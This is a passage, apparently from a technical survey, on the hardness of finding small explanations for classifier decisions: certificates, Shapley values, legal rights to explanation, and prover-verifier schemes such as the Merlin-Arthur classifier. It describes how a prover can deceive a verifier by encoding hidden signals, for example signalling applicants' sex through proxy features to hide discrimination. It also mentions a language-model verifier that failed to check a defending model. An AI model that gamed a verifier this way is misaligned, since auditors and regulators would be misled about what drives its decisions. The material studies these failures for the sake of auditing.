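If the detector is also a decision tree, the task gets no harder, because the two trees can be combined into a single tree of polynomial size. Amir and colleagues state the same for free binary decision diagrams, whose branches may rejoin, but their claim would imply P = NP. One such diagram can check the clauses of a formula, using a separate copy of a variable for each occurrence, and another can check that the copies agree. Deciding whether some input satisfies both diagrams therefore solves SAT, whereas deciding whether some input satisfies a single diagram is easy.

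Amir and colleagues concede that good detectors are hard to build. Recognising realistic images is often harder than the original classification task. Their detector also gives only a yes-or-no answer, so the results do not cover explanations that depend on how likely each input is.

Restricting attention to realistic inputs can also hide what a classifier responds to. Wäldchen and colleagues defend uniform sampling with the example of a faulty boat detector that responds only to water. If boats always float on water in realistic pictures, the boat's pixels meet the condition above even though the detector ignores them. An auditor who wants to know how a model will behave in new conditions needs the unrealistic inputs, but realistic ones may be more useful for explaining a single decision under familiar conditions.

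### Attribution scores

Many popular methods give each feature a score instead of selecting a set. The best-known scores are Shapley values, which come from game theory. To define them, we fix the features at their values in x one at a time, in random order, while the rest remain random. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the probability of output 1 when we fix that feature. For Φ at (1,1,0), features 1 and 2 each get 2/24 and feature 3 gets 5/24.

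These scores add up to 3/8, because the probability rises from 5/8 with no features held to 1 with all of them held. The sum always equals this total change, so you could use the exact scores to work out how many inputs have output 1. Computing Shapley values exactly is therefore #P-hard for circuits. It takes polynomial time for decision trees, and sampling can estimate the scores for other models.

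Even a good estimate of the scores doesn't replace a certificate. Scores of 2/24, 2/24 and 5/24 for features 1, 2 and 3 don't show that feature 3 alone determines the output, or that features 1 and 2 together do.

### Heuristics and the law

Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a nearly smallest certificate for every ReLU network. Wäldchen and colleagues conclude that one has to rely on heuristics and test them thoroughly. The missing guarantee matters more when a heuristic returns a large set, because a user given 500 features cannot tell whether five would have been enough. If the heuristic returns only five and a separate check confirms that they preserve the decision, the user has a small explanation regardless of how hard the search was.

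One can check an ε-error certificate by sampling, and try to check an exact one with a SAT solver or network verifier. An exact certificate must include at least one feature from every set of changes that flips the output, and this sometimes lets one prove that a certificate is as small as possible. At (1,1,1), changing x₁ or x₂ alone flips the output of Φ, so no exact certificate is smaller than {1,2}.

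Artelt and colleagues consider what hardness means for laws on explanation, such as the EU's AI Act. Their own theorems are about counterfactual explanations, which recommend a change to the input that would produce a requested prediction. The best one minimises a weighted sum of the prediction error and the cost of the change. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within even an exponential factor of this minimum. This holds for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, sums of decision trees and nearest-neighbour models. (For exact certificates of a non-constant classifier, the factor is never more than n.)

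Despite these results, Artelt and colleagues think such explanations can be useful. They suggest asking for an explanation with reasonable properties instead of the best one, and note that imperfect heuristics often produce useful explanations. If an application requires optimal explanations, some types of model are unsuitable. Artelt and colleagues add that regulators and companies must consider carefully whether heuristic explanations meet the legal requirements.

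A right to explanation could therefore be enforceable even though small explanations are hard to find. A law could require an ε-error certificate with at most ten features and let the company find it by any method. The regulator would only need to check it, which takes a few hundred or a few thousand runs of the model. A company that could not find one would have to use a simpler model or leave the decision to a person. A right to the shortest possible explanation would be much harder to enforce, because someone would have to verify that no shorter one exists.

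### Certificates from an untrusted prover

Complexity theorists model this division of labour as an interactive proof, in which a powerful but untrusted prover exchanges messages with a verifier that has little computing time. The verifier should almost always accept a true claim if the prover follows the protocol (completeness) and almost always reject a false one, whatever the prover does (soundness).

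Blanc and colleagues suggest applying this idea to their algorithm for finding certificates with a SAT solver. If the solver finds a counterexample to a proposed certificate, anyone can check it, but if it reports that none exists, the algorithm has to accept the report without checking it. Interactive proofs can provide the missing check. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that a prover can convince a fast randomized verifier of any true statement that an algorithm can decide with a polynomial amount of memory. This includes the statement that a given set is a smallest ε-error certificate, although the prover still has to do the hard computation.

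Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues developed a more practical version, the Merlin-Arthur classifier. Their method trains a new classifier, Arthur, rather than explaining an existing network. Arthur receives only a selected part of each input and outputs one of two classes or "don't know". One program, Merlin, selects features that lead Arthur to the correct class, while another, Morgana, selects features that lead it to the wrong one. Arthur's input does not identify which program made the selection.

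Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur could develop a code. Suppose pictures of boats and pictures of islands all contain sea and sky. Merlin could select the sea for every boat and the sky for every island, and Arthur would always be right, although neither feature distinguishes the classes. Morgana breaks this code by selecting the sky in a picture of a boat, which leads Arthur to answer "island". To avoid such mistakes, Arthur has to answer "don't know" when shown sea or sky, so Merlin has to select features that do distinguish the classes.

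Here, completeness is the share of inputs that Arthur classifies correctly with Merlin's features, and soundness is the share on which Morgana fails to make Arthur name the wrong class. Both can be measured on test data. What one wants to know is the precision of Merlin's features, which is the probability that another input with the same feature belongs to the same class. If completeness is at least 1 − c and soundness at least 1 − s in each class, and the classes are equally large, then the average precision is at least

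1 − c − r·s / (1 − c + r·s), where r = κ/α.

The number α compares how often Morgana and Merlin succeed when one of Merlin's features is available to both. The number κ measures an irregularity in the data that Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues call asymmetric feature correlation. With c = s = 0.05, the formula guarantees a precision of 0.90 if r = 1 and 0.61 if r = 10. If r = 20, it guarantees only 0.44, which is below the 0.5 precision of a feature that carries no information.

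An example with κ = 6 shows how the irregularity arises. One class has six pictures with a different fruit in each, and a seventh with six different fish. The other class has six pictures with a different one of these fish in each, and a seventh with all six fruits. Every fruit and every fish occurs once in each class, so each has a precision of 0.5. Yet if Merlin selects a fruit for the first class and a fish for the second, Arthur is right on six of the seven pictures in each class, and Morgana can mislead him only on the seventh.

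Nobody can yet confirm that κ is small for a complex dataset. κ is at most the number of features Merlin could select from one input, but if he may select any set of pixels, this number is exponential in the number of pixels. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues therefore assume that κ and 1/α are bounded by constants. They also conjectured that exploiting a large κ is computationally hard for Merlin, and Wäldchen later proved this for the worst case.

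The proof turns a graph into a dataset, with one data point outside the class for each node and two data points in the class for each link. For each link, Merlin can send an honest feature, which occurs only in the class, or a deceptive one, which also occurs in the data points for the link's two ends. If soundness allows Arthur to be wrong on k data points outside the class, the best deception uses the links among the k nodes with the most links between them, and finding those nodes is NP-hard.

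In this argument, hardness protects against deception, but worst-case hardness is weak protection because a cheating company needs to succeed only on its own dataset, which may be an easy case. Wäldchen acknowledges this and calls for an average-case result.

Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues tested whether a company could hide discrimination. They used census data with 12 features and trained the system to accept only men, with Merlin selecting a single feature and paying a penalty for selecting sex. When they ignored soundness, Merlin signalled a person's sex by selecting education for men and working hours for women. When they required soundness of at least 90%, Merlin selected sex again despite the penalty. Under a heavier penalty, Merlin stopped selecting sex, but accuracy fell to 45% and the discrimination stopped.

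They had removed marital status and relationship from the data because both correlate strongly with sex. With these features included, Merlin could use them to signal sex even when soundness was required. The method shows which features a decision depends on, but people still have to judge whether using them is discriminatory.

In a second test, on pairs of MNIST digits, the measured precision was always above the bound computed with r = 1. The bound was close to the measured precision when Merlin could select many pixels but far below it when Merlin could select only a few.

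Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues propose that regulators require high completeness and soundness from commercial classifiers, such as those used in hiring. An auditor would measure soundness with a separate Morgana and then inspect Merlin's features for protected attributes. This works only if the auditor's Morgana is about as good at finding features as the company's Merlin. With 14 features, the auditor can try all 3,432 sets of seven, but exhaustive search is impossible for images.

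*Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) extends the method from pixels to higher-level concepts. *Trust but Verify* (2026) uses a similar setup with language models, where one model defends an answer and another, the verifier, questions it. The verifier was not trained for this role, so nothing guarantees completeness or soundness. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields, its verdicts were little better than chance because it lacked the knowledge to check the arguments.
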